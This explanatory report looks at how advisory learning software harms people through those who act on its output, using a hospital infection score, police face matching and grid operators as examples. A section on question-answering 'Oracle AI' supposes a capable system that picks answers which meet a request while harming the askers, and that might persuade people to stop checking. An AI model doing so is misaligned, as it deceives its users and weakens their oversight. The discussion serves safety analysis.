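# How learning software without physical controls can cause harm through the people who use it

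## What does it mean for software with no physical controls to harm someone?

Advisory software gives people information and takes no action itself. It estimates a patient's chance of falling ill, ranks loan applicants, proposes a match for a face on a camera recording, or answers a question in ordinary prose. Much of it now has a learning component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Because this software does not turn motors or open valves, it affects the world only through what people do or don't do after reading its output.

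The running example is an invented hospital where software reads each patient's record once an hour and calculates the chance that the patient has a dangerous infection. The number appears beside the patient's name on a screen at the nurses' station, and it turns red at 20 per cent or more. The software gives no drugs, orders no tests and calls no one. One afternoon a nurse with a full ward sees a man at 69 per cent and a 71-year-old woman at 6 per cent. She goes to the man and leaves the woman for the evening round. The woman has the infection. Without the screen, the nurse would have gone round the beds in order and reached her by three o'clock. Instead, a doctor sees her at eight, and by then her kidneys are failing.

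### Where the number comes from

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the hospital's model uses only heart rate and temperature (a real one would probably use many more readings). It first adds them up with weights:

z = −4 + 0.06 × (heart rate − 80) + 1.2 × (temperature − 37)

It then converts z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1 using the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The man has a heart rate of 120 and a temperature of 39 °C, so his z is 0.8 and his p is 0.69. The woman, with a heart rate of 82 and a temperature of 38 °C, has a z of −2.68 and a p of 0.06.

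The developers used a computer to find the weights −4, 0.06 and 1.2 from the records of past patients whose outcome the hospital already knew. They started from arbitrary weights and had the computer work out p for every patient. It gave each prediction a penalty of −ln p if the patient had turned out to be infected and −ln(1 − p) if not. For an infected patient, a p of 0.69 gives a penalty of 0.37 and a p of 0.06 gives 2.8, so confident mistakes get much larger penalties. Fitting the weights means shifting them slightly in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeating this until the total stops falling. The large models that write prose have billions of weights and a more elaborate formula, but their developers fit them by the same kind of repeated small adjustments.

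The 6 per cent is an estimate. At best, it means that about six of a hundred past patients with readings like the woman's had the infection. Two readings cannot settle whether she has it. The model also has no input for the blood-pressure drug she takes, which slows her heart. Without the drug, her heart would be beating at 110, her p would be 0.27, and her name would be red. Even if the developers had added an input for the drug, they might have had too few past patients on it to fit a sensible weight.

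Nothing broke in the hospital, and the program calculated correctly. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in products, argues that learned models have no meaningful functional specification (a statement of the right output for each input, which a tester could check them against). It therefore recommends that engineers treat every such model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system, which in the hospital is mostly people, around its mistakes.

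The score is also more than background data. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) puts a probability or a prediction in the same group of outputs as a diagnosis or a recommended dose. A measured organ volume or a cleaned-up image goes in a different group.

### Harm and hazard

From here on, harm means injury to health, or a serious loss of liberty, livelihood or property. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, and IMDRF narrows this to health when it discusses patient safety. Under either definition, a man jailed for a month because of a false face match has not been harmed if his health is unaffected. Both definitions seem too narrow for software that advises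 police officers and lenders as well as nurses.

At the other end, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a "loss" as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, including a damaged reputation or a dissatisfied customer. This definition suits an engineer who has a client to satisfy, but it is far too broad for judging whether advisory software does serious harm, since any program can annoy a customer.

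Saying that the software harmed the woman also means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the screen had shown 27, or if there had been no screen, she would have been treated hours earlier. If the nurse would have come at eight o'clock regardless, the score only failed to help her, which is less serious than harming her.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas define it more strictly as a state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the position of the nearest city and the direction of the wind, which the plant's engineers don't control. They warn against confusing hazards with their causes. For example, brake failure can cause the hazard of an aircraft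 being too close to other objects on the ground. They also exclude states the system must be in to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight".

In the hospital, the miscalculated 6 per cent in the computer's memory is a cause. The hazard is a state of the ward in which the staff, relying on the screen, believe an infected patient is at low risk. Whether she dies depends on how aggressive the bacteria are and how strong she was to begin with, much as the outcome at the power plant depends on the wind. Other causes could put the ward in the same state even if the software worked perfectly, such as a thermometer that reads low or a colleague who types her readings into the wrong record.

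### The control loop

Safety engineers use a standard diagram to show how one thing keeps another within bounds. Leveson and Thomas explain it with a thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, and its goal is to keep the room between, say, 19 and 21 degrees. The air in the room is the controlled process. A thermometer, the sensor, provides feedback about the temperature, which the controller uses to update its model of the process. In a device this simple, the model is little more than "18 degrees". The controller uses its goal and model to determine the control action, "heat on". An actuator, perhaps a valve on the boiler, turns that signal into warm air. The thermometer then measures the new temperature, and the loop repeats.

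Any link can fail, but the controller's model deserves the most attention. If the thermometer hangs in direct sunlight, the model will have the room at 24 degrees when it is actually at 15. The valve stays shut and the room gets colder, even though every part is working as its makers intended. Engineers call a human controller's model a mental model, and it can be wrong in the same way. For example, a pilot who thinks the aircraft is climbing when it is descending will correct for a climb.

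The actuators and sensors in a control loop may also be human, as Leveson (2020) points out in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* Leveson complains that engineers who draw such loops usually forget how often people do the controlling. In this report, "physical actuator" means a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, valve or pump. "Human intermediary" means a person whose decision or action comes between the software's output and its effect in the world.

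On the ward, the controlled process is the patient's body. The sensors are the thermometer, the pulse monitor and the colleague who types their readings into the record. The nurse is the controller, and her goal is that no infection goes untreated. Her control action is to call the doctor, and the doctor's hands and the drip pump carry out the treatment. She uses the software's score to update her mental model of the ward, and may conclude, for example, that bed 12 can wait. The software is on the feedback side of the loop, like an instrument for a quantity that nobody can measure directly.

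The drawing changes if the hospital changes its rules. Suppose management decides that a nurse must call the doctor for every red name and need not look into the others. The software is then in effect the controller and the nurse is its actuator, although nobody has changed the program. Leveson and Thomas note something similar in their handbook about TCAS, the aircraft system that displays an instruction to climb or descend when two planes are on course to collide. Pilots have to follow those instructions, so in some respects TCAS controls the pilots. But Leveson and Thomas also stress that an arrow in such a drawing shows only that an instruction can pass along it, not that anyone obeys. A nurse may ignore a red name despite the strict rule. A nurse who is free to decide may still follow every score, for instance because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when other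 available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the automation fails to flag.

A low score also reduces the feedback that could correct it. A thermostat gets a new reading every minute, even after a bad one, but nobody draws blood from a patient who seems safe. The nurse therefore has no laboratory result to show that the 6 per cent is wrong, and keeps misjudging the woman's risk until the woman looks ill.

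### With and without someone in between

A self-driving car has a learning component much like the hospital's. It estimates from a camera image whether a pedestrian is in the road, and it can also be wrong, for instance when the person looks unlike the people in its training data. But here no person decides whether to act on the estimate. If it is high, the driving software sends a command to the brakes, and a physical actuator applies them within a fraction of a second. If it is low, the car drives on. *Safety* draws the same distinction between software that actuates directly and software that presents results on which people act, such as a program that suggests an unsafe radiation treatment to a physician. It argues that safety problems can arise either way, even though software by itself cannot be unsafe.

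Between the car and the ward there are intermediate arrangements, and IMDRF sorts medical software along this scale:

| Degree of autonomy | What happens to the output |
|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers it when deciding what to do |
| Supervised | It takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene |
| Conditionally autonomous | It takes effect without a user for some results only |
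| Autonomous | It takes effect without any user |

The hospital's software is non-autonomous by design. That description is accurate for the patients with red names, because the nurse sees the number, looks at the patient and decides. It is less accurate for everyone else. IMDRF's example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings by itself and sends only the abnormal ones to a clinician. A busy ward can end up using its software this way without anyone having planned it. The woman in bed 12 was filtered out like this, so no one considered whether to accept her score.

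What a human intermediary is worth shows in the arithmetic of risk. IMDRF gives the usual definition, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A glossary chapter, *Definitions and Terminology*, traces the idea to a paper of 1711 by the mathematician De Moivre, who defined risk as an expected value: multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. With advisory software the probability is itself a product of several others. For harm that comes from following a wrong output:

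P(harm) = P(output is wrong) × P(person follows it, given that it is wrong) × P(harm, given that the person followed it)

Count a score as wrong if it is below 20 per cent and the patient has the infection. Suppose this happens to one patient in 100, that the staff go along with half of these scores, and that a fifth of the patients concerned then come to serious harm. The result is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one patient in 1,000. If the software decided on treatment by itself, the middle factor would be 1 and the figure would double. If the nurse followed 95 per cent of the wrong scores, her presence would make almost no difference. (False alarms that draw her away from sicker patients are a separate route to harm and need a separate calculation.)

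All three numbers are made up, and real ones are hard to get. IMDRF says there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software fails, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the rest where possible. In the hospital example, the rest depends on the behaviour of the staff and the condition of the patient, neither of which appears in the program.

Software like the hospital's raises three questions. Can its output be one of the causes of serious harm when it only provides information? How do the people around it fail to catch a wrong number, so that it affects a patient, a suspect or a machine? And how could anyone show, before the software is used, that it and its users are safe together?

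## Can information by itself be a cause of harm?

Safety engineers have a standard argument that information cannot cause harm by itself. McDermid (2002), in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, observes that damage happens in two basic ways: energy goes where nobody intended, or a harmful material such as a toxin escapes. Software is not a harmful material and stores little energy, so McDermid concludes that it cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. Leveson makes the same case in a column in *Communications of the ACM*, writing that software cannot catch fire or explode and releases only bits.

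If a lack of energy made the hospital's infection score harmless, it would also make the software in autopilots and railway signals harmless, because that software releases nothing but bits too. McDermid names aircraft controls and railway signalling among the systems whose safety depends heavily on software, so the argument should not reassure a vendor of advisory software.

Leveson argues against judging a component apart from the system around it. The inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, which exploded. Firing a gun is safe in an empty desert but dangerous in a crowded shopping mall, even though the gun is the same. So nobody can call the infection score dangerous just from reading its code, or safe because it only displays a number.

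The ward also fits the old picture of energy and toxins better than it first appears. The harmful material is the bacteria in the woman's blood, and the staff can contain it with antibiotics. The software's figure of 6 per cent delayed those antibiotics. McDermid's method for finding such contributions first considers whether software that works exactly as specified can still help to bring about a hazard, and then considers functions that are missing, unwanted or wrong. The hospital's software applied its formula correctly and still contributed to a hazard.

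Leveson also holds that accidents from unsafe control most often start with a controller who has a wrong picture of the process, such as a driver who does not see the pedestrian. The column gives no count to support "most often" and relies on some forty years of work that included reading hundreds of accident reports. If the claim is even roughly right, advisory software deserves more suspicion than its lack of physical controls suggests, because its only function is to supply that picture.

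### Hazards made of information

IMDRF acknowledges that software without hardware may pose no "physical" hazard to which anyone could easily attribute a harm. It points to the performance-related hazards in ISO 14971, which involve things such as the availability, integrity and delivery of data. The standard separates these from energy, chemical and biological hazards. IMDRF calls the performance-related hazards that matter most to software information-related hazards, and gives delayed, inappropriate and erroneous information as examples.

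An information hazard is a state in which a person or another system has information that is wrong, late, missing or misleading. (Some writers use the phrase for true facts that are dangerous to spread, which is a separate subject.) The 6 per cent score the nurse saw was wrong. If the screen had frozen at noon, her information would have been late, and if nobody had entered a patient in the system, that patient's score would have been missing.

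IMDRF also separates direct from indirect harm. Software that controls the delivery of a drug by itself can injure a patient directly. When software only informs someone, IMDRF describes the possible harm as a "reduction of effectiveness", a phrase it borrows from standards on device security and hospital networks. Effectiveness falls when a person or product receives no data, inadequate or incorrect data, or data at the wrong time or rate. On this account, a bias that gets into a decision-making system is a harmful reduction in effectiveness even if no patient has suffered from it.

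That last step stretches the meaning of "harm". A ward that makes slightly worse decisions than it used to is more likely to hurt someone, but it may never do so. It seems clearer to call reduced effectiveness a hazard and to keep "harm" for the injury. Regulators have to look for hazards anyway, so the stricter wording makes no practical difference. IMDRF's document also sets out an agreed vocabulary and contains no count of patients injured by bad information, so it is good evidence of how regulators reason but not of how often such injuries happen.

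### When machine learning is a safety matter

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) starts from other authors' definition of safety for engineering in general. Every outcome has a cost that society can measure, such as a level of illness. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost passes some threshold, so a dull film recommendation is not a harm. Risk is the expected cost, which an engineer can calculate when the probability of each outcome is known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when those probabilities are unknown because of a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. Safety means keeping risk and epistemic uncertainty low wherever the costs are high enough to be harmful.

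Ordinary training covers only part of this. Developers would like the model h that minimises the expected penalty

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

where X stands for the readings, Y for the true outcome and L for the penalty on a mismatch between the two. They can't calculate it, because they don't know the full distribution of patients. They minimise the average over m past cases instead:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

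Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why a system with a low average loss may still be unsafe. The past cases may come from a different population. They may also include almost nobody from some part of the right population, such as patients on the woman's blood-pressure drug, and for those patients the output depends mostly on the kind of formula the developers chose. An average over thousands of cases is also a poor guide to results for the handful of patients on one ward on one afternoon. Finally, L usually measures how far a prediction is from the truth, without regard to the harm an error causes. The hospital's developers penalised a prediction of 6 per cent for an infected patient by 2.8 whether the patient recovered in a week or died.

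Varshney and Alemzadeh then divide the uses of machine learning into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Is it a safety issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-physical systems | Surgical robots, self-driving cars, the smart grid | Yes, because accidents have a high human cost in real time |
| Decision sciences | Prison parole, medical treatment, loan approval | Yes, because bad outcomes are severe and people feel them almost at once |
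| Data products | Placing web advertisements, recommending media, filtering spam | Typically not, because any severe consequence is delayed and hypothetical |

Varshney and Alemzadeh use the term "decision sciences" for advisory software, so their position contradicts the view that software without actuators is harmless.

Their exemption for data products is less convincing. They imagine someone whose life turns out worse after seeing an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a higher-paying one, but do not count "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue. They add that little uncertainty remains because firms can train these products on billions of examples and test them on millions of clicks.

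Delay is a weak reason to deny that information can cause harm, because the threshold in the general definition concerns how severe an outcome is, not when it occurs. Varshney and Alemzadeh list safe food and water among the familiar kinds of safety, and lead in drinking water harms people over years. IMDRF explicitly asks manufacturers about harms that could occur "distantly" from the software's use. In one IMDRF example, software searches health records for signs of prediabetes, an early marker of diabetes, and shows doctors only the patients above a cutoff. IMDRF considers the risk comparatively low because nothing is urgent and doctors have time to check, but it still notes a possible distant harm to patients whose cases the software never presents for review.

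The objection that the harm is hypothetical is harder to dismiss, because usually nobody can name a victim of a spam filter. But risk in this framework is an expected cost, so a tiny probability of harm to each person can add up to a significant risk across a very large number of people. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a filter handles a billion messages a day and wrongly blocks one hospital recall letter in every ten million messages. That makes 100 lost letters a day. If one in a thousand of these leads to a late diagnosis of a serious illness, the filter contributes to about 36 late diagnoses a year, which would matter to a safety engineer even though the risk to any single user is small.

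Large-scale testing doesn't help here either. From a million clicks, a firm can learn precisely how often people click, but it learns nothing about recall letters unless someone measures those too. Varshney and Alemzadeh make the same complaint about penalties that ignore harm to people.

The claim still holds for the typical case. Most misplaced advertisements and lost newsletters do very little harm, and they don't each warrant the scrutiny given to a brake controller. The class is a fair guide to where engineers should spend their effort first. But it shouldn't exempt a product from scrutiny, because it is based on the type of product, while the harm depends on what people do with the information. Chatbots supply information much as a search page does, and people have since linked some deaths to them.

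### Health, liberty and money

Wrong decisions about parole and loans count as harm only in the broad sense of the word, which takes in liberty and money.

The narrow physical sense of harm has advantages. Injuries and deaths are comparatively easy to recognise, and nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. According to IMDRF, the narrower definition also makes regulators prioritise changes that they must review to protect public health.

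When the harm is a loss of liberty or money, people can dispute whose point of view counts. Varshney and Alemzadeh studied how loans for solar panels are approved for poor people in rural India. The applicant wants the loan regardless of ability to repay, the lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society wants fair treatment across religions and castes. Surnames in that region strongly indicate both religion and caste. Using them made the model's predictions a couple of percentage points more accurate but its results less fair, so whether the model improved depends on whom one asks, which is not the case when a brake fails. One remedy they discuss is a fairness margin, which limits the expected harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else. The 5/4 comes from a rule of thumb about discrimination, and another society could choose a different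 number.

Even so, a purely physical standard would rule out harm from software for police officers and lenders before anyone had examined a case. Mental health is part of health under either definition, and IMDRF lists psychological injury among the harms whose severity manufacturers should assess. It is sensible to use the broad definition with a high threshold, and to count different kinds of harm separately so that nobody adds refused loans to deaths. The main answer is the same under either definition, because both count the woman's kidney failure as harm.

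### The person who decides

A more serious objection is that, even if all of this is true, the nurse caused the injury. She read the screen, was free to ignore it, and left the woman for the evening round. On this view, the software's output was only an opinion, and the nurse's voluntary decision broke the causal chain between that opinion and the injury.

One test of causation is counterfactual dependence, which means that one event would not have happened without the other. The woman's injury depends in this way on both the low score and the nurse's choice, and the score is no less a cause because the choice was one too.

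The test does need a stated comparison. Suppose the software misses a second patient, whom the staff would also have missed without it. A correct score would have saved him, so his injury depends on the error, but he would have been injured even if the hospital hadn't bought the software. He can complain that the product is bad, but not that the purchase made him worse off.

Counterfactual dependence is also too broad a test. A thief might use the red names to find patients too ill to guard their bags. The theft would not have happened without the screen, but few people would blame the makers of the infection score for it. The nurse, unlike the thief, did what the makers wanted her to do. Hospitals buy risk scores for their staff to act on, and every such score is sometimes wrong, so the makers could foresee that a nurse would one day act on a wrong one. She acted voluntarily, but she relied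 on a false statement of the risk.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, older technology also caused harm by misinforming the people who used it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish attributes their wrong decisions to wrong information. Headlines blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened. That may well be true, but they intervened because their instruments misled them. Nobody has attributed a death directly to the accident,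 so it is evidence that bad information can wreck a reactor and come close to causing something worse.

How much blame a person deserves for acting on software's output depends on their real power to reject it. A nurse has that power over a score only if she has time to check it, evidence from outside the software, and the authority to overrule it. Elish calls someone blamed without that power a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

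Elish's opening example is the Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that the safety driver faced a charge of negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. The paper finds the same pattern in AI products more generally, where having a "human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for what happens downstream.

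*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Usually, a doctor either accepts the software's recommendation or replaces it with their own decision. The doctor may not know that a diabetes tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and the tool's advice may make them doubt their own assessment. Deciding before consulting the software helps only when the doctor and the software agree.

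The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes how doctors risk a negligence claim if they reject good advice from software or follow bad advice. The Society supports doctors who face such claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. Both of its case studies are hypothetical. In one, a GP follows software that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and the patient bleeds so badly that she needs surgery. In the other, a radiologist misses the signs of lung cancer on an x-ray after reassurance from the software.

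Both doctors had more power to refuse than the nurse did. The GP's patient had reported recent diarrhoea and vomiting, and the radiologist could look at the x-ray itself. The nurse had a full ward and nothing to draw her to bed 12. The Society's conclusion reflects this, since in both doctors' cases it wants the developer and the doctor to share liability.

Who pays compensation is a poor guide to what caused the injury. Lawton and colleagues explain that in England and Wales a patient can sue the doctor far more easily than the software company. A product claim requires costly expert proof of a defect, and software sold without hardware appears not to count as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to the Medical Protection Society, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, does treat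 standalone software as a product. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may also presume that a defect caused the damage if that is at least probable. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, argue that healthcare should settle such responsibilities before it adopts the software.

Calling software a cause carries the opposite danger. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), which concerns AI agents, argues that rules which treat software as something that decides or understands shift accountability to a subject that doesn't exist. It would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configured the system. The warning is fair, because somebody at the hospital or the vendor chose 20 per cent as the level for red, and somebody left out the blood-pressure drug. An investigation that stopped at "the score was wrong" would miss them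 both. But holding them entirely responsible goes too far in the ward example, because if the woman had been grey and shivering when the nurse walked past, the nurse would deserve part of the blame.

### Systems that only answer questions

The software on the ward is simple, and it does harm by being mistaken. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) consider a far more capable system. They see no strong reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level, and worry that a system well beyond it would have great power to direct the future according to flawed goals. One proposed precaution is to build an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They conclude that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

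According to the argument for danger, people ask such a system questions because they mean to act on the answers, so the answers have effects. Any question has many possible answers, and the system chooses one by some standard. If that standard differs even slightly from what the askers want, a more capable system will be better at finding answers that meet the standard but don't serve the askers. Suppose a government asks for the quickest way to shorten hospital waiting lists. A plan that quietly discourages the sickest people from registering would satisfy the request. The officials might not notice, since they asked because they could not work out the consequences themselves. Their formal power to refuse the plan therefore gives little protection.

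The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI*, an overview of the debate, reports a more sweeping argument that answering a question is never passive. According to this argument, very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so it needs a process to select the correct ones, and a process that selects for something already has a goal.

Selecting correct answers does not by itself show that a system steers the people who read them. A pocket calculator also picks one right number out of countless wrong ones, and the hospital's developers found their product's weights by optimisation, yet neither product is trying to change anything on the ward. The conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that the developers rewarded answers during training for their effect on readers. A system trained on its users' approval would come close to meeting that premise, but the claim that a particular system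 was trained this way needs its own evidence.

Another reply is that askers can keep their questions narrow, compare the answers with other sources and decline to act. This works well when an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof that a reader can follow line by line. It works badly for the waiting lists, because the real test of the plan comes after the government has adopted it. The reply also assumes that people will keep checking and that the answers won't persuade them to stop. Researchers have only begun to measure how persuasive such software can be.

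The argument is conceptual and gives no probabilities, but it shows that removing the actuators does not cap the harm a very capable system could do, because people can carry out whatever it recommends. An answer-only design also does not stop a user from passing each answer straight to a machine, or from adopting a policy of always doing what the system advises. The rule that nurses must call the doctor for every red name is a small version of such a policy.

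## How is the software connected to people and machines, and how does its error reach them?

A wrong output from advisory software has no effect until someone uses it. The damage then depends on who that person is, how soon they must act, and what else they know. A grid operator, a detective, a radiotherapy planner and a patient at home may all use the output of a learning component, but they aren't equally likely to catch its mistakes.

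### Four people who receive advice

Grid operators work from a control room to keep the flow on each power line within its limit, because congestion can lead to a blackout. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes them as highly trained engineers with few tools that suggest what to do. They mostly looked for a remedy by hand and then tested it in a simulator. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, expects learned software to give operators real-time recommendations so that they can decide faster, according to its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

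Suppose such a program recommends opening a switch to relieve one line, but its data doesn't show that a neighbouring line is out for repair. If the operator opens the switch, the power moves to a third line and overloads it. The simulator would reveal the problem if someone had entered the repair and the operator still took the time to run it, but a faster decision leaves less time to do so. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a way to study this by measuring operators' trust and workload when they use a learned assistant in a simulated control room.

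When a face-matching program suggests a name for a man on a shop's camera, a detective can take a week to find out where the named man was that evening. If the match is wrong and nobody checks, the police can arrest the wrong man, as has happened in real cases. The error then harms the suspect rather than the detective who used the software. The suspect knows where he was, but the detective hears it only after the arrest and by then may take it for a lie.

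The radiotherapy planner gets the output later still. IMDRF lists outlines of organs on a scan among the outputs that people use midway through care, for example to plan treatment. An error in such an outline can injure a patient, though IMDRF's term for it, "data", sounds harmless. Suppose software draws the outline of a patient's spinal cord a centimetre too far to the left, and a technician saves the file. Days later, a planner sees a clean line on the scan, with nothing to show whether a doctor checked it, and uses it to aim a radiation beam around the cord. The machine delivers the dose to the cord itself.

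When a patient uses software at home, no professional checks its output before the patient acts on it. In one of IMDRF's examples, software collects data from a wearable monitor and shows people with heart failure the trends, to help them watch their risk of ending up in hospital. If a faulty sensor makes a worsening trend look flat, the patient stays at home. In a second version, the patient's doctor also sees the data. IMDRF expects this to make some hazards less likely, because the doctor knows what the trends mean and the patient no longer has to judge when to report them. It adds that the software must then serve two kinds of reader, so adding a trained user doesn't always lower the risk.

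The table gives rough judgements about these four examples. None of the entries is a measurement.

| Who receives the output | Time to check | Independent information | Power to refuse | Can anyone undo the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator | Minutes or less | Simulator and meters, unless they share the bad data | Full on paper, weak in an emergency | The switch closes again, but a blackout may already have hurt people |
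| Detective | Days | Alibi, phone records, witnesses | Full | Release is possible, but the time in jail is gone |
| Radiotherapy planner | Days | The original scan | Full, with little prompting to use it | Only before the first dose |
| Patient at home | Hours or days | Symptoms | Full | Only if the patient gets help in time |

Having time to check the software's output is not enough to protect people from its errors. The planner has far more time than the grid operator, but may assume that whoever saved the outline also checked it. The patient is completely free to ignore the app, but has little information for deciding whether to do so.

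Independent information seems to me the wrong thing to cut back on, because the other three columns help much less without it. Even with a week to spare and full authority, a person can't correct an error that nothing else reveals. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies a similar test to software tools. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

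### When advice turns into control

Software can stop being advisory even if people still call it that. For example, a benefits officer might have to decide whether to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, but reading a file properly takes fifteen, so the officer approves nearly everything. In practice, the software decides who gets paid and the officer carries out its decisions, much like the nurse who had to call the doctor for every red name.

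In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that people are always involved somewhere in AI systems, so their presence alone is little evidence of safety. They ask whether those people can override a single decision, stop an effect before it happens, and notice when the system has started to fail. They add that automation spreads a person's attention over more activity, so people know the system less well just as their oversight matters more. EASA likewise warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

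An officer who approves nearly all of the software's outputs may still be checking them carefully. If the software is wrong once in a thousand cases, a careful officer will approve 999 of them. A better measure of the officer's checking is the acceptance rate of wrong advice, which is the share of the software's wrong outputs that the officer follows. Measuring it requires someone who knows which outputs were wrong.

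Google openly moved its data-centre cooling software from advising operators to controlling the equipment. Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software at first, in 2016, recommended settings, which operators vetted and applied by hand. The operators found this too laborious but still wanted the savings. The later version took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, chose the settings and applied them itself.

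The engineers added safeguards when they made that change. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and a local control system checked the rest against its own limits. Operators could take back control at any time. The engineers also gave up some possible savings by restricting the software to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Gamble and Gao were describing their own company's product, so their claim that it ran safely needs outside confirmation. But the design shows what safeguards a company may add once it admits that software is in control. The benefits office has made the same change without admitting it, and it has no attentive officer and none of these safeguards.

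The other boundary case has no physical actuator. Kroll and Berzins give e-mail delivery as an example of software that produces its effect without a human step. A program that automatically closes a benefit claim works the same way. It changes a record without an official's decision, the payment stops, and a family can't pay its rent. Because the program closes the claim itself, it is not advisory software, even if it closely resembles a version that only recommends closing the claim. An assessor therefore needs to know which records the software can change, whom it can message, and which machines it can move.

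People can still oversee this kind of software, though mostly after it has acted. Kroll and Berzins describe how e-mail operators watch figures on blocked and delivered mail, adjust the filters, and remove fraudulent messages from inboxes after delivery. A sudden jump in blocked mail will show up in these figures, but one missing hospital letter won't.

### The routes from output to injury

The hospital's infection score can hurt people in several ways, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

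A false alarm turns a healthy patient's name red. The patient may get a strong antibiotic they do not need, while the nurse spends ten minutes away from someone sicker. Repeated false alarms also cause harm later. IMDRF asks manufacturers to consider "notification fatigue", in which users grow so used to alerts that they stop reacting, even to true ones.

The woman in bed 12 was injured because of a missed warning. Missed warnings are harder to catch than false alarms, because a false alarm at least brings someone to the bedside. Lowering the threshold for red from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would have caught her, but it would also have marked many healthy patients red and tired the staff sooner.

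A wrong ranking matters when there isn't enough of something for everyone. Suppose five intensive-care beds are free and the software ranks six patients. If it swaps the first and second, both still get a bed, but if it swaps the fifth and sixth, the wrong patient is sent back to the ward, even if their scores differ by only one point. That patient's own score may have been accurate, and the other patient's too high.

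A risk score can give users misplaced confidence because the number is wrong or because of how the screen displays it. If 15 in 100 patients with a score of 6 per cent turn out to have the infection, a nurse who reads the score correctly will still underestimate their risk. The screen may also display a score based on two readings the same way as one based on forty, which gives the nurse no reason to look for more evidence.

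Correct output can still do harm if it arrives late. The hospital calculates scores once an hour, so a patient who worsens at a random moment waits half an hour on average for a new score, plus however long a colleague takes to type in the readings. That delay may be acceptable for an infection that develops over a day, but output that late would be useless to a grid operator with an overloaded line.

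Finally, people can misread correct output. A tired nurse might take a 6 per cent chance of infection to mean "no infection". Kroll and Berzins cite two disasters involving older automation, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the collision at sea of the American destroyer John S. McCain in 2017. Both crews were well trained but misread the signals from their equipment, and people died. Users can also reject good advice because it surprises them. Kroll and Berzins mention studies in which people rated machine advice as worse than human advice, whatever its quality, but followed the machine advice more often. Asking users whether they trust the software is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do.

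Software output that goes into records reaches people and machines by a longer route. In an example from Kroll and Berzins, software recommends maintenance steps for a vehicle engine, and technicians carry them out. The records then show those steps coming before each successful repair, so the next version of the software recommends them too. Nobody learns whether less maintenance would have worked as well. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers software that helps to schedule aircraft inspections, where the more serious mistake would be inspecting too late. A mechanic who misses a crack because of the schedule may never have seen the scheduling software.

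### Counting the harm

The earlier three-part formula for the risk from a wrong output can be split into finer steps, to follow the output along such a route:

expected harms = cases × P(wrong output) × P(seen) × P(followed) × P(act is harmful) × P(not recovered)

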